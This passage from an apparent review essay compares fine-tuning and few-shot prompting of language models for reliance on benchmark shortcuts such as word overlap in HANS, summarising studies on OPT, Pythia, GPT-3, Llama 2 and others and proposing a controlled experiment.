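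Model size also complicates this comparison. Awadalla and colleagues found little relation between size and robustness, but they checked this with fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. Some of the prompted models were far larger, and a relation that appears only at those sizes would not have shown up.

One of their comparisons does hold the model constant. They fine-tuned several GPT models on between 16 and 1,024 examples, keeping the original output layer, and effective robustness fell as the number of examples rose. This fits the idea that more training ties a model more closely to its dataset, but the models did not necessarily get worse at other datasets. In the invented example above, a model that goes from 80 in domain and 62 out of domain to 90 and 73 loses all 7 points of its effective robustness, even though its out-of-domain score rises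 by 11 points.

### The same models and the same number of examples

GPT-3 has about 500 times as many weights as the RoBERTa model it was compared with. Mosbach and colleagues removed this difference by fine-tuning and prompting the same seven OPT models, which are open models from Meta that were all trained on the same text. They range from 125 million to 30 billion weights. For each size and method, the researchers drew ten random sets of sixteen examples, balanced between the two labels. They tested models given RTE or MNLI examples on the word-overlap part of HANS, and models given QQP examples on PAWS-QQP.

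Fine-tuning produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The researchers tested the checkpoint with the best in-domain accuracy and, separately, the one with the best accuracy on HANS itself. The table shows the average HANS accuracy of the fine-tuned models minus that of prompted models of the same size, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the fine-tuned models were more accurate on average.

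| Number of weights | RTE, chosen in-domain | MNLI, chosen in-domain | RTE, chosen on HANS | MNLI, chosen on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 and 350 million | 0 to 1 | about 0 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 | 15 | 12 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

The columns for in-domain selection are the fairer test, because someone worried about an unknown shortcut has no challenge set to select with. In those columns, fine-tuning scores 8 to 12 points higher than prompting at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters and roughly the same at 30 billion. Fine-tuning should have scored lower than prompting if, with the same number of examples, it made models rely more on word overlap.

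The ties among the small models are weaker evidence. Prompted models with up to 6.7 billion weights scored close to 50% on HANS, and the smallest fine-tuned models did no better. A model can score 50% by guessing or by following the overlap rule on every item, so these results cannot show which method uses shortcuts more.

The larger models did not do well either. With prompting, the 30-billion-weight model averaged 60.5% on HANS after RTE examples and 56.7% after MNLI examples. With fine-tuning and in-domain selection, the 13-billion-weight model averaged about 64% and 61% respectively. Results varied a great deal between runs, and only four of the 30-billion-weight model's ten prompted runs with MNLI examples generalised well.

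The same data can reproduce the earlier conclusion in favour of prompting if one compares models of different sizes. The prompted model with 30 billion weights leads the fine-tuned model with 350 million, about the size of RoBERTa, by 9 points after RTE examples and 7 after MNLI examples, entirely because of the difference in size.

Differences between models can also be much larger than differences between methods. Mosbach and colleagues compared their 56.7% for prompted OPT with the 75.3% that Si and colleagues reported for GPT-3, but the OPT figure covers only word-overlap items, while the GPT-3 figure covers all three HANS rules. On the word-overlap items alone, GPT-3 averaged 92%, about 36 points higher than OPT, though both models were given sixteen MNLI examples. That gap is three times the largest difference between methods with in-domain selection.

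The paraphrase experiment provides almost no evidence about shortcuts, because the models had not learned the task. With prompting, the largest OPT model averaged 42.0% on QQP, where always giving the more common label would score 63.2%. Only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat that baseline. The HANS results, however, also appeared in a second family of models, Pythia. With sixteen RTE examples and in-domain selection, fine-tuning led by 5 points at 1.4 billion weights, 8 at 6.9 billion and 6 at 12 billion, and the methods tied at 2.8 billion. This matters because Pythia's pretraining text probably contains little material resembling benchmark tasks.

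### Choosing a checkpoint

Mosbach and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning outperforms prompting both in-domain and out of domain in models with 30 billion parameters. But in-domain, their tables show the prompted model ahead by 6 points on MNLI, or by 10 if the fine-tuned checkpoint is the one that did best on HANS. The out-of-domain claim depends on choosing checkpoints by their accuracy on HANS. Some of the paper's main graphs also use checkpoints chosen this way, so they show what fine-tuning can achieve when HANS itself guides the choice. When checkpoints were selected in-domain, only the largest models generalised well.

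The choice of checkpoint matters because a model can change how it solves the task during training. In some runs, accuracy on HANS fluctuated heavily or changed abruptly after about 75 updates. Two checkpoints from one run can therefore have similar in-domain accuracy but rely on the overlap rule to very different degrees, because this reliance barely affects accuracy on the benchmark's own test items.

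Mosbach and colleagues argued that a few challenge items are enough to choose a good checkpoint. They fine-tuned the model with 13 billion weights on three different sets of 128 examples and measured its accuracy on HANS throughout training. Accuracy on 50 random HANS items correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on all of HANS, which was enough to separate checkpoints that generalised well from ones that did not. A sample of 50 would be less useful for finer distinctions, since a measured accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 7 points.

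Although fifty items is a small number in practice, it is large in this comparison, where the models learned from only sixteen examples. By the reasoning Perez and colleagues applied to prompts, a system that uses sixteen examples for training and fifty for selection has benefited from sixty-six, most of them from the challenge set. The prompted models should then get the same fifty items for choosing the wording and examples of their prompts. Collecting such items also requires knowing which shortcut to look for, and HANS did not yet exist in 2018.

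Training set size also affected accuracy. When the researchers increased it to 128 examples, the larger OPT models became more accurate on HANS, even with in-domain selection, while the smallest models improved only in-domain. The larger models' gains could be consistent with the decline in effective robustness that Awadalla and colleagues found, because effective robustness can fall while out-of-domain accuracy rises. Awadalla and colleagues also used smaller models.

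### Thousands of examples

Researchers normally fine-tune on far more than 16 or 128 examples, and the original worry was about models fine-tuned on thousands. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples and compared it with the original model prompted with up to seven examples. This comparison uses the same model but different amounts of data.

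On tasks with a fixed set of labels, fine-tuning did not reduce out-of-domain accuracy. A model fine-tuned on MNLI did better than the prompted original on RTE and on inference items written by GPT-3. A model fine-tuned on PAWS did better on QQP and on another set of similar sentences. In sentiment classification, the best fine-tuned results roughly matched the prompted ones. However, none of these out-of-domain sets was a challenge set for the training data's shortcuts. RTE may share MNLI's word-overlap pattern, and PAWS was built to remove that pattern from QQP, so PAWS is unusually good training data.

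Fine-tuning had the opposite effect when the model had to write text. After training on one set of news summaries, the model did worse than the original model on summaries from two other sources. After training to write questions about social situations, it did worse at writing questions about tweets and science, and adding examples to its prompt did not close the gap. Yang and colleagues suggested that what a model learns transfers more easily to a new domain when the set of labels is small, whereas the range of possible texts changes from one dataset to another.

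Their measure for written answers may explain part of the drop. It compares an answer's wording with a reference text, so a model that has learned to write very short summaries scores lower on a dataset with longer references, even if its summaries are accurate. The model would have picked up a habit from one dataset, as Brown and colleagues feared, but the lower score would not show that it had stopped understanding articles. The measure might also explain some of the robustness of prompting in question answering, where the expected answer length differs between datasets.

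### New facts in the prompt or in the weights

The best evidence for prompting when the data are matched comes from Google DeepMind. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash facts it could not have already known, either by fine-tuning it on them or by putting all or a large part of the training set in the prompt. They then tested it on conclusions that followed from the facts but were not stated in them.

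One dataset, from earlier work by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, describes fictional celebrities. For some, the name always comes before the description, as in a sentence stating that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. In the test, the model sees the description and has to choose the name from four options. With the facts in its prompt, the model got nearly every question right. After fine-tuning on 3,600 examples, it got almost none right, although random guessing would have gotten 25% right.

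A score so far below guessing means that the model had learned something that led it to the wrong answer. The training data also included a second group of celebrities, whose names sometimes came after their descriptions. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always chose names that had appeared in that position. Answering with such a name fits all the training data but fails on every test question, so this rule is a shortcut in the sense used here. The prompted model was given the same one-sided data but did not follow the rule.

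The difference was smaller on other tests than on the celebrity questions. One dataset had a hundred comparisons of invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Prompting was still better on this dataset. Invented words seem to be harder to use in a long prompt, since prompted accuracy on the celebrity questions also dropped considerably when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense.

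Another dataset tested syllogisms. The model learned, for instance, that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and then had to pick which of six statements correctly related troff and yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, but prompting did much better. The researchers suggested that the fine-tuned model may have been connecting words that occurred together, which happens to work for some syllogisms but fails when "all" becomes "some".

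The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects with their properties. The researchers based it on real facts but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. The fine-tuned model could reverse some facts it had learned in only one direction, perhaps because other facts in the same structure supported the reversed statement. Prompting was still better overall, though it hardly helped with categories the model had learned only one fact about. With a smaller version of the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

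These experiments give the prompted and fine-tuned models the same data, but the models have to use it differently. A prompted model can look up the relevant sentence as it answers, while a fine-tuned model has to recall it from weights that were trained to predict the sentence in its original order. Classifying sentence pairs doesn't require looking up a fact from the examples, because the test item contains everything needed for the answer and the examples only show what the task is. The advantage that Lampinen and colleagues found for prompting may therefore not apply to shortcuts in benchmarks like MNLI.

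### Adding inferences to the training data

Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to improve fine-tuning. Before training, they prompted a language model to work out consequences of the training data, then added these to the training set. In one prompt, they asked for rephrasings and reversals of a single sentence. Given "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model might add "glon are less dangerous than femp". In another, they included the entire training set and asked what followed from combining one document with the rest.

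After this, fine-tuning matched prompting on the celebrity questions and did better on many of the other tests. The added sentences only stated conclusions from the original data that the fine-tuned model had not drawn by itself. Splitting longer documents so that each sentence became a separate training example helped, probably because the model learns little from a sentence that the preceding text already makes easy to predict.

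The gain from added inferences, like McCoy and colleagues' retraining experiment, suggests that fine-tuned models learn shortcuts more because of gaps in their training data than because their weights change. But new examples help only if they cover the right gaps, and asking for reversals fixes a failure that researchers already know about.

### Formal languages

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, April 2026) compares the two methods using only artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings that a grammar can produce. One rule, for example, replaces a symbol with "3 1" half of the time and "1 2 3" the other half, and further rules combine these pieces into longer strings. The researchers taught 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, to recognise these languages by giving them up to 1,024 strings without any instructions,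 either in a prompt or as training data.

The researchers changed one symbol in each correct string to make it ungrammatical, then measured how well the model separated the correct strings from the altered ones. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the model gives a random correct string a higher probability than a random altered one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They did not directly compare the probabilities that fine-tuning and prompting gave to correct strings, because fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the input, and both affect those probabilities in ways unrelated to learning.

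With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Prompting scores varied much more between models. With at most 32 examples, they averaged 0.78 for the Qwen family and 0.59 for Llama 3. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the same language in most models, though prompting came close in a few, such as Mistral 7B.

Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the resulting languages. Fine-tuning and prompting did equally well, and both worked only for the language closest to the original. The researchers call this out-of-distribution generalisation, but the tie is weak evidence about shortcuts because the test differs from a challenge set such as HANS. A model that has learned inference correctly gets every HANS item right. But a model that has learned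 the original grammar perfectly should reject many strings from a changed one, so a low score may mean that it learned the original grammar well.

Ghosh and colleagues also measured which strings were hard for each method. These were largely the same for both methods after a few examples, but less so as the number of examples grew, so results from sixteen examples may not hold for a thousand. When they repeated the MNLI comparison, they found, as Mosbach and colleagues had, that fine-tuning generalised better out of domain. They warned that models may have seen such public datasets in pretraining, but the result confirms that the disagreement is not simply a failure to replicate.

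### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the early and later studies disappears when the prompted and fine-tuned models are the same size. The amount of training also matters. Ghosh and colleagues pointed out that Awadalla and colleagues trained their models for only two to five passes through the data, compared with forty in the OPT experiments. A model that stops early may have learned mostly the easiest cues, although this would not explain why effective robustness kept falling as the number of examples grew.

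The remaining results disagree mostly because they measure different abilities, and a method could be good at one and bad at another. HANS tests whether a model avoids a particular wrong rule when it labels sentences. The question-answering datasets test whether it can handle new topics and ways of asking, and the celebrity questions test whether it can use a fact in a new direction. Only HANS and PAWS were designed to catch benchmark shortcuts, and of the two, only HANS has an informative comparison between the methods on equal models. That comparison doesn't support the claim that changing the weights makes a model use shortcuts more, but it covers one shortcut, at most 128 training examples, and models that did poorly with both methods.

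None of these studies tested a model released after 2024, and Ghosh and colleagues left instruction-tuned models for future work. It is therefore unknown whether the near tie at 30 billion weights would hold for current models, which perform much better when prompted and may have been trained on inference tasks.

An experiment on a current open-weight model could settle the question. Researchers would write new sentence pairs after the model's release, so that the pairs could not be in its original training data, and build in a cue that agrees with the correct label on 90% of the training pairs. They would give the model the same 16, 128 or 1,000 pairs, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. Current context windows can hold 1,000 pairs, so the experiment could vary the number of examples and the method separately. An open model is necessary because a company that offers fine-tuning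 as a service may not disclose how it fine-tunes the model, as Mosbach and colleagues noted of GPT-3.

The main measure would be the model's accuracy on new pairs where the cue is right minus its accuracy on pairs where the cue is wrong. The difference would be near zero for a model that ignores the cue and 100 points for one that relies on it completely. The researchers would use the same in-domain items to choose both checkpoints and prompts. In a second analysis, they would use the same fifty challenge items for both choices. They would let either both versions of the model or neither write out their reasoning before answering.

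A comparison of fine-tuning and prompting would need more than ten runs for each condition. If accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, ten runs per method would leave a standard error of about 3.6 points on the difference between the methods, which is too large to detect a true difference of 5 points reliably. Forty runs per method would reduce the standard error to about 1.8 points.

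If reliance on the cue rose with the number of examples under fine-tuning but stayed low under prompting, Brown and colleagues would be right that updating the weights on narrow data is the problem. If it rose equally under both methods, the problem would be the number of examples, and few-shot scores would deserve more trust only because few-shot prompts contain so few examples.

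## Do few examples protect a model from shortcuts?

Finnveden's argument assumes that a few-shot model sees too few examples of a benchmark to learn its shortcuts. This is plausible for weak or rare cues, but a strong cue can match the label on every example in a prompt. Suppose a cue agrees with the label on 90% of a benchmark's items. A random set of sixteen examples has a 0.9<sup>16</sup> ≈ 18.5% chance of containing no exception, and a 33% chance of containing exactly one. The chance of no exception is 66% with four examples and about 1 in 38,000 with 100.

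A prompt with few examples therefore gives weak evidence for a cue and often contains no counterexamples, especially when exceptions are rare. About 99% of random sixteen-pair prompts from MNLI would contain no exception to the strict word-overlap rule.

As Michael argued, when the examples fit more than one rule, the model's answers depend on which rule it already favoured. A few-shot model that uses a shortcut may have learned it from its examples, or it may have learned it in earlier training and the examples did not correct it. Researchers can't tell which from a single score on a challenge set. They need a comparison, such as the same model with no examples, or with the cue removed from its examples.

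### Few-shot fine-tuning

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) ran the clearest test of few-shot fine-tuning in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They used RoBERTa-large, which, like BERT, learned from text by filling in hidden words. For MNLI, they placed a hidden word between the two sentences and compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes", "Maybe" and "No". "Prompt-based" in the title refers to this format, and the fine-tuning still changed the model's weights.

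They tested the model before any training on the task, then fine-tuned it on between 16 and 512 examples per label, drawing five random samples of each size. They repeated the experiment with SNLI and its own challenge set, the Scramble Test. The table shows accuracy. For the fine-tuned models, this is the median over the five samples.

| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
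| Before training on the task | 51.1% | 62.6% | 49.7% | 64.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 512 examples per label | 84.3% | 54.8% | 88.1% | 50.1% |
| The same, with a penalty on weight change | 82.7% | 60.2% | 87.6% | 55.4% |

Fine-tuning made the model much more accurate in-domain and less accurate on both challenge sets. The largest change was on HANS's word-overlap items, where accuracy reached 100% when the hypothesis followed from the premise and fell below 10% when it did not. The model had relied on overlap much less before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning increased its use of the shortcut. Utama and colleagues described this as destroying useful knowledge from pretraining, although the model had scored only 62.6% before fine-tuning on a test where guessing gives 50%.

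They suggested that the small training sets contained few or no counterexamples. MNLI's overall figures support this. A random sample of 1,536 pairs (512 per label) would contain about nine with complete word overlap and only one exception to the overlap rule. A sample of 48 pairs (16 per label) would usually contain no pair with complete overlap. The model therefore cannot have learned the strict rule directly from the smallest training sets. It may have learned the looser rule that more shared words make "follows" more likely.

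Their remedy was to keep the weights close to their pretrained values. They minimised

*L* = α*L*<sub>FT</sub> + (1 − α)(λ/2) Σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>*)²

where *L*<sub>FT</sub> is the ordinary fine-tuning error, θ<sub>i</sub> is a weight's current value and θ<sub>i</sub>* is its pretrained value. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between the two terms. A weight that moves twice as far from its starting point adds four times as much to the penalty. The training program gradually gave the ordinary error more influence.

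With 512 examples per label, the penalty lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points and recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS. With 32 per label, the penalty raised accuracy by 41 points on word-overlap items where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, but lowered accuracy by 15 points on those where it did. Some of the gain therefore came from the model answering "follows" less often. Freezing the model's lower layers instead of using the penalty gave mixed results. Changing the number of passes through the data made little difference to the pattern, so the researchers thought the number of examples mattered more than the length of training.

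Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, using sixteen MNLI examples per label. The model then scored 98.7% on HANS items where the hypothesis followed from the premise and 7.4% where it did not. The average, 53%, is close to the results for the smallest OPT models that Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned. Kavumba and colleagues did not report scores from before fine-tuning, so their experiment alone cannot show where the shortcut came from. Given what Utama and colleagues found with the same model, fine-tuning probably contributed a good deal.

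Kavumba and colleagues also tested cause-and-effect questions from COPA. In one item, a host cancels a party, and the model must decide whether she worried that she would catch the flu or was certain that she had it. The researchers shuffled the words within each answer, and RoBERTa still chose correctly 78% of the time. They classified an item as containing a cue if most models solved it with the words shuffled. A model fine-tuned on eight normal examples scored 83.0% on those items and 55.7% on the rest. However, shuffled answers still contain words such as "certain" and "flu", which are legitimate evidence about the cause, so some of the gap may reflect differences in question difficulty.

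COPA also has cues that help predict the answer without the question. Fine-tuning on a few examples did seem to protect the model from these. With 32 examples, it scored 77.7% on items with such cues and 76.8% on items without them. With 100 examples, the scores were 84.6% and 80.0%. Finnveden's premise predicts this pattern, in which a cue becomes useful to the model only after it has seen enough examples.

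The researchers' corresponding split of MNLI is harder to trust. To find items with cues, they trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone and reported 90.1% accuracy. RoBERTa scored 89.1% with both premise and hypothesis in the earlier comparison with GPT-3, and Gururangan and colleagues got only 53.9% from hypotheses alone.

### Cues planted in a prompt

A model can also learn a shortcut from its prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, using prompts with four labelled examples. They added a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of examples with one label, such as positive reviews, and added the same cue to test items with a different label. A model that relied on the cue instead of judging the review would label these test items incorrectly.

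They tested two GPT-2 models and four OPT models on three sets of reviews and one set of offensive posts. The figures below are averages of the OPT results over the four datasets, weighted equally.

| Number of weights | Original accuracy | Drop with planted word | Drop with planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84% | 9 points | 30 points |
| 2.7 billion | 83% | 5 points | 31 points |
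| 6.7 billion | 87% | 9 points | 30 points |
| 13 billion | 90% | 19 points | 33 points |

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models exploit shortcuts more. Results with the planted word support this for the largest OPT model, but the planted sentence affected all four sizes about equally. On product reviews, the sentence lowered the largest model's accuracy by 35 points and the smaller models' by 49 to 59. Tang and colleagues also reported the size trend in a task that asked for a film director's name, but the OPT results don't support it, since a planted word lowered the smallest model's score by 16 points and the largest model's by 7.

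There is much stronger evidence that the effect exists than that it depends on model size. Adding the cue only to the prompt changed accuracy on ordinary test items by less than 5 points, and adding it only to the test items changed accuracy by less than 4 points. The large drops occurred only when the cue was in both places. The models are very unlikely to have already associated "This is a shortcut." with positive reviews, so they must have learned the connection from the prompt.

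A cue in just one of a prompt's eight examples caused a larger drop than a cue in four of them. The drop also generally shrank as the researchers increased the number of examples from two to eight, so having fewer examples made the OPT models more vulnerable. For three of these models the drop was largest with two examples, and for the largest model it was largest with four examples.

The models may be copying from the prompt, a tendency Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. If "This is a shortcut." came just before "positive" in the prompt, a model might repeat "positive" without treating the sentence as a property of the review. This would fit the finding that cues had the most effect at the end of an example, next to the label, and the least at random positions. But the models also used subtler cues, including biblical and Shakespearean style, which copying a phrase is less likely to explain.

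These results contradict the general claim that a model cannot learn a shortcut from a few examples. They are weaker evidence against Finnveden's conclusion about scores, because a shortcut learned from the prompt inflates a few-shot score only if it also works on the benchmark's test items. An accidental pattern in four random examples usually does not hold in the rest of the benchmark, so a model that follows it will score lower. Tang and colleagues also made their cues perfectly consistent within the prompt, whereas most natural cues are weaker. They did not test inference tasks, because few-shot prompting worked poorly on them.

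### Examples that fit two rules

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the prompts contained no exceptions. Each prompt had sixteen examples that fitted two rules equally well, and the labels, 0 and 1, gave no hint about the task. In one prompt, every example labelled 1 was a positive film review and every example labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could represent either the opinion or the subject. The researchers then tested the model on items where the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

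The experiments used two versions of GPT-3: davinci, which was trained only to predict text, and text-davinci-002, which was also trained to follow instructions. Both usually classified reviews by sentiment and ignored features such as length and the word "food". In those cases, a bias toward sentiment from earlier training protected the models against a shortcut that the prompt could not rule out.

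On MNLI and a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, davinci tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002 tended to follow the intended label. Si and colleagues suggested that instruction training might have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. On a set of online comments, neither model clearly favoured toxicity over other features, such as the length of a comment or the group it mentioned.

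The researchers also changed the prompts to steer the models towards the intended task. The table shows how often the models chose the intended label when the two rules disagreed, averaged over every task except opinion, where the models already did well.

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% |
| Label words that describe the task | 51.4% | 66.2% |
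| An instruction that names the task | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| An explanation after each example | 53.9% | 66.0% |
| Some examples that contradict the other rule | 52.4% | 68.5% |

Examples that contradicted the shallow rule helped both models, but davinci still followed the intended label only about half the time. An instruction helped text-davinci-002 more than the contradicting examples did, but had almost no effect on davinci. A few examples can therefore fail to determine which rule a model follows, and including a few that contradict the shallow rule may not be enough to change that.

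This design measures a preference the model had before it saw the prompt, but that preference may affect its answers only when the examples make both rules plausible. A model might rely on word overlap when given these sixteen examples but not when given only a plain description of inference. Testing whether the model uses the shortcut without examples requires a zero-shot comparison.

### Shortcuts that precede the examples

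*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares prompts with no examples to prompts with three random MNLI examples. Its test collection, Shortcut Suite, covers six shortcuts. Three are the HANS rules about word overlap, unbroken runs of words and complete grammatical units. For the other three, the researchers altered MNLI pairs by adding a phrase with a negation, repeating an irrelevant phrase at different positions, or rewriting the premise in biblical English.

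On HANS examples where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, five of the eight chat and instruction-tuned models tested were less accurate on all three rules with examples in the prompt than without them. The Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights improved on all three. GPT-4 did slightly worse on two but rose from 80% to 92% on the third.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's results illustrate the change. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy when the hypothesis follows from the premise, and the second is accuracy when it does not.

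| Examples in the prompt | Word overlap | Unbroken run | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% / 83.8% | 58.6% / 58.3% | 67.5% / 40.2% |
| From MNLI | 93.3% / 38.7% | 91.3% / 23.3% | 96.7% / 9.3% |
| From the challenge sets | 86.3% / 90.3% | 81.7% / 56.3% | 82.3% / 35.0% |

Three MNLI examples made the model much more likely to answer "follows". On unbroken runs and grammatical units, it gained almost as much on one half as it lost on the other, so its average barely changed. On word overlap, its average fell from 77% to 66%. The examples may have taught it a shortcut, strengthened one it already had, or made it favour one answer. Because they were ordinary MNLI pairs, with no planted cue to add or remove, the comparison can show that the examples caused the change but not which of these explanations is right.

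The last row suggests that the choice of examples matters more than whether there are any. Compared with no examples, examples from the challenge sets raised accuracy on all three rules, from 77% to 88%, 58% to 69%, and 54% to 59%. These figures give equal weight to items where the hypothesis follows and items where it does not. Accuracy also rose on the negation, position and style sets. Yuan and colleagues wrote that the model still did worse with these examples than with none, but that is true only in two columns, and only for items where the hypothesis does not follow. Since the examples came from the same source as the test items, the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of exceptions.

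Yuan and colleagues also concluded that larger models use shortcuts more, with or without examples, but their Llama 2 results support this only with examples. In the few-shot test, accuracy on word-overlap items where the hypothesis did not follow was 75% for the model with 7 billion weights, 49% for 13 billion and 4% for 70 billion. Without examples, all three models scored between 40% and 42% on those items, and the largest did best on the corresponding items for the other two rules. The relation to size therefore depended on the test, as it did in the planted-cue experiment.

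The altered MNLI pairs add evidence that a model can rely on cues that no examples introduced. With no examples, GPT-4 scored 85.6% on the original pairs and 54.3% after the researchers added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses. The phrases were supposed to leave the correct label unchanged, but GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often when they were present. However, some of the phrases, such as "and nothing comes from nothing", are not true by definition. A careful reader might doubt that the premise supports them, so a shortcut may not explain the full 31-point drop.

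### Examples that contradict a shortcut

A random MNLI prompt rarely contains exceptions to the word-overlap rule, but researchers can choose examples that break it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built prompts of sixteen HANS examples and balanced the labels as closely as possible, so about half the examples in each prompt contradicted the rule. They measured the gap in accuracy between items where the hypothesis followed from the premise and items where it did not.

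| Model | Accuracy, no examples | Gap, no examples | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 72.2% | 26 points | 75.4% | 16 points |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 72.6% | 55 points | 75.3% | 49 points |
| Alpaca-7B | 51.3% | 32 points | 49.6% | 40 points |

All three models had a large gap before they received any examples, so the prompt cannot have taught them the shortcut. Around eight exceptions narrowed the gap for two of the models but did not remove it. By contrast, one example could teach a model a new shortcut in the planted-cue experiment. A model may learn a connection from a prompt very quickly but still struggle to give up one it already has.

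Sun and colleagues attributed the shortcut to instruction tuning and training on human feedback, because the corresponding base models had no clear gap. The comparison supports this only moderately. With sixteen examples, LLaMA-7B scored 57% and GPT-3 scored 63%, so neither did the task well enough for the lack of a gap to be strong evidence. T5-XXL is better evidence because it scored 69.5% without examples and had no gap, but its accuracy fell to 50% with examples.

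Their conclusion also seems to conflict with the results of Si and colleagues, whose instruction-tuned model used shallow features less than the base model did. The labels may explain the difference. Si and colleagues used 0 and 1, while Sun and colleagues initially used "Yes" and "No". If instruction tuning had taught the model to associate shared words with "Yes", that association would affect its answers less when it had to use unfamiliar labels.

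Sun and colleagues tested this idea on ChatGPT by replacing "Yes" and "No" with arbitrary labels such as "A4" and "B6". In one set of prompts with sixteen examples, the gap fell from 23 points to less than 1, while accuracy fell only from 72% to 69%. With four examples, there was no longer a gap in favour of "follows", but accuracy was only 45%, because the model could not infer what the labels meant. When the researchers used arbitrary labels throughout and explained the task in the first example, ChatGPT scored 74% with four examples, again with no gap in favour of "follows". Adding an instruction to ignore word overlap helped little.

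These results suggest that ChatGPT had the information it needed for many items and that the familiar labels made it rely on word overlap. But a general preference for "Yes" can also produce a gap between the two halves, and changing the labels removes that preference too. To separate the causes, researchers would need items with little word overlap and the familiar labels. If the model also answered "Yes" too often on those, overlap would not be the whole explanation.

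### In-context learning trained from scratch

If prompted models bring shortcuts from earlier training, a different kind of training might make them better at ignoring cues. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) studied this in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, using small transformers trained from scratch, mostly on numerical descriptions of images. The main task was to distinguish land birds from water birds, and the background matched the type of bird in 90% of the examples.

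The researchers first trained the model to predict the next label in sequences of up to 512 labelled examples. It memorised the task in its weights and ignored the examples, so its accuracy on birds with unusual backgrounds was about the same after 512 examples as after two. The researchers then shuffled the numbers that described the images, using a new order for each sequence. The model now had to use the examples, but it was still about 5 points less accurate on birds with unusual backgrounds than on the rest. The gap was much larger when they made the background easier to detect.

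A context of 512 examples contained about 51 exceptions, so the model had evidence that the cue could fail. During training, however, the bird it had to classify usually matched its background too, so using the background reduced the error. The researchers then kept the cue in the examples but made it useless for the birds the model had to classify. The resulting model relied on the background much less and outperformed standard methods on the version with the stronger cue.

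The skill was narrow when training covered only one task. The model learned to ignore bird backgrounds, but on images with a stronger background cue than it had trained on, it classified every typical bird correctly and every unusual one wrongly. Training on many pairs of animal and plant categories with varied cues helped it handle new categories, but it still failed completely on the stronger background cue.

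Harutyunyan and colleagues found the same problems with ordinary training on MNLI, using negation words as the cue. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to discount a cue in its context, and that ordinary training does not necessarily teach it to. But the models had only about 80 million weights and no language-model pretraining, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often large language models discount such cues.

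### Reasoning before the answer

Yuan and colleagues also asked models to write out their reasoning before answering, which often undid much of the harm from examples. On word-overlap items where the hypothesis did not follow, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights scored 4% with a few examples that had no reasoning and 66% with examples that included worked reasoning. Its accuracy on items where the hypothesis did follow fell from 100% to 78%, but its average across the two kinds of item rose from 52% to 72%.

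Written reasoning only partly fixed the problem. Adding it to the few-shot prompt raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 9% to 22% on grammatical-unit items where the hypothesis did not follow, but the model had scored 40% with neither examples nor reasoning. The reasoning can also contain the shortcut. Gemini-Pro had to judge whether "The professor recommended the bankers" followed from a sentence in which a manager near the professor recommended them. It wrote that the two sentences had the same meaning and wrongly answered that the second followed from the first.

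The newest models in these prompting experiments date from 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat with the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Many of those newer models reason at length before they answer, so the older few-shot results may overstate how much they use shortcuts. A repeat would need to test each model on newly written sentence pairs, using prompts with no examples, with ordinary examples, and with examples that contradict the cue.

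## How closely does few-shot accuracy follow the pretraining data?

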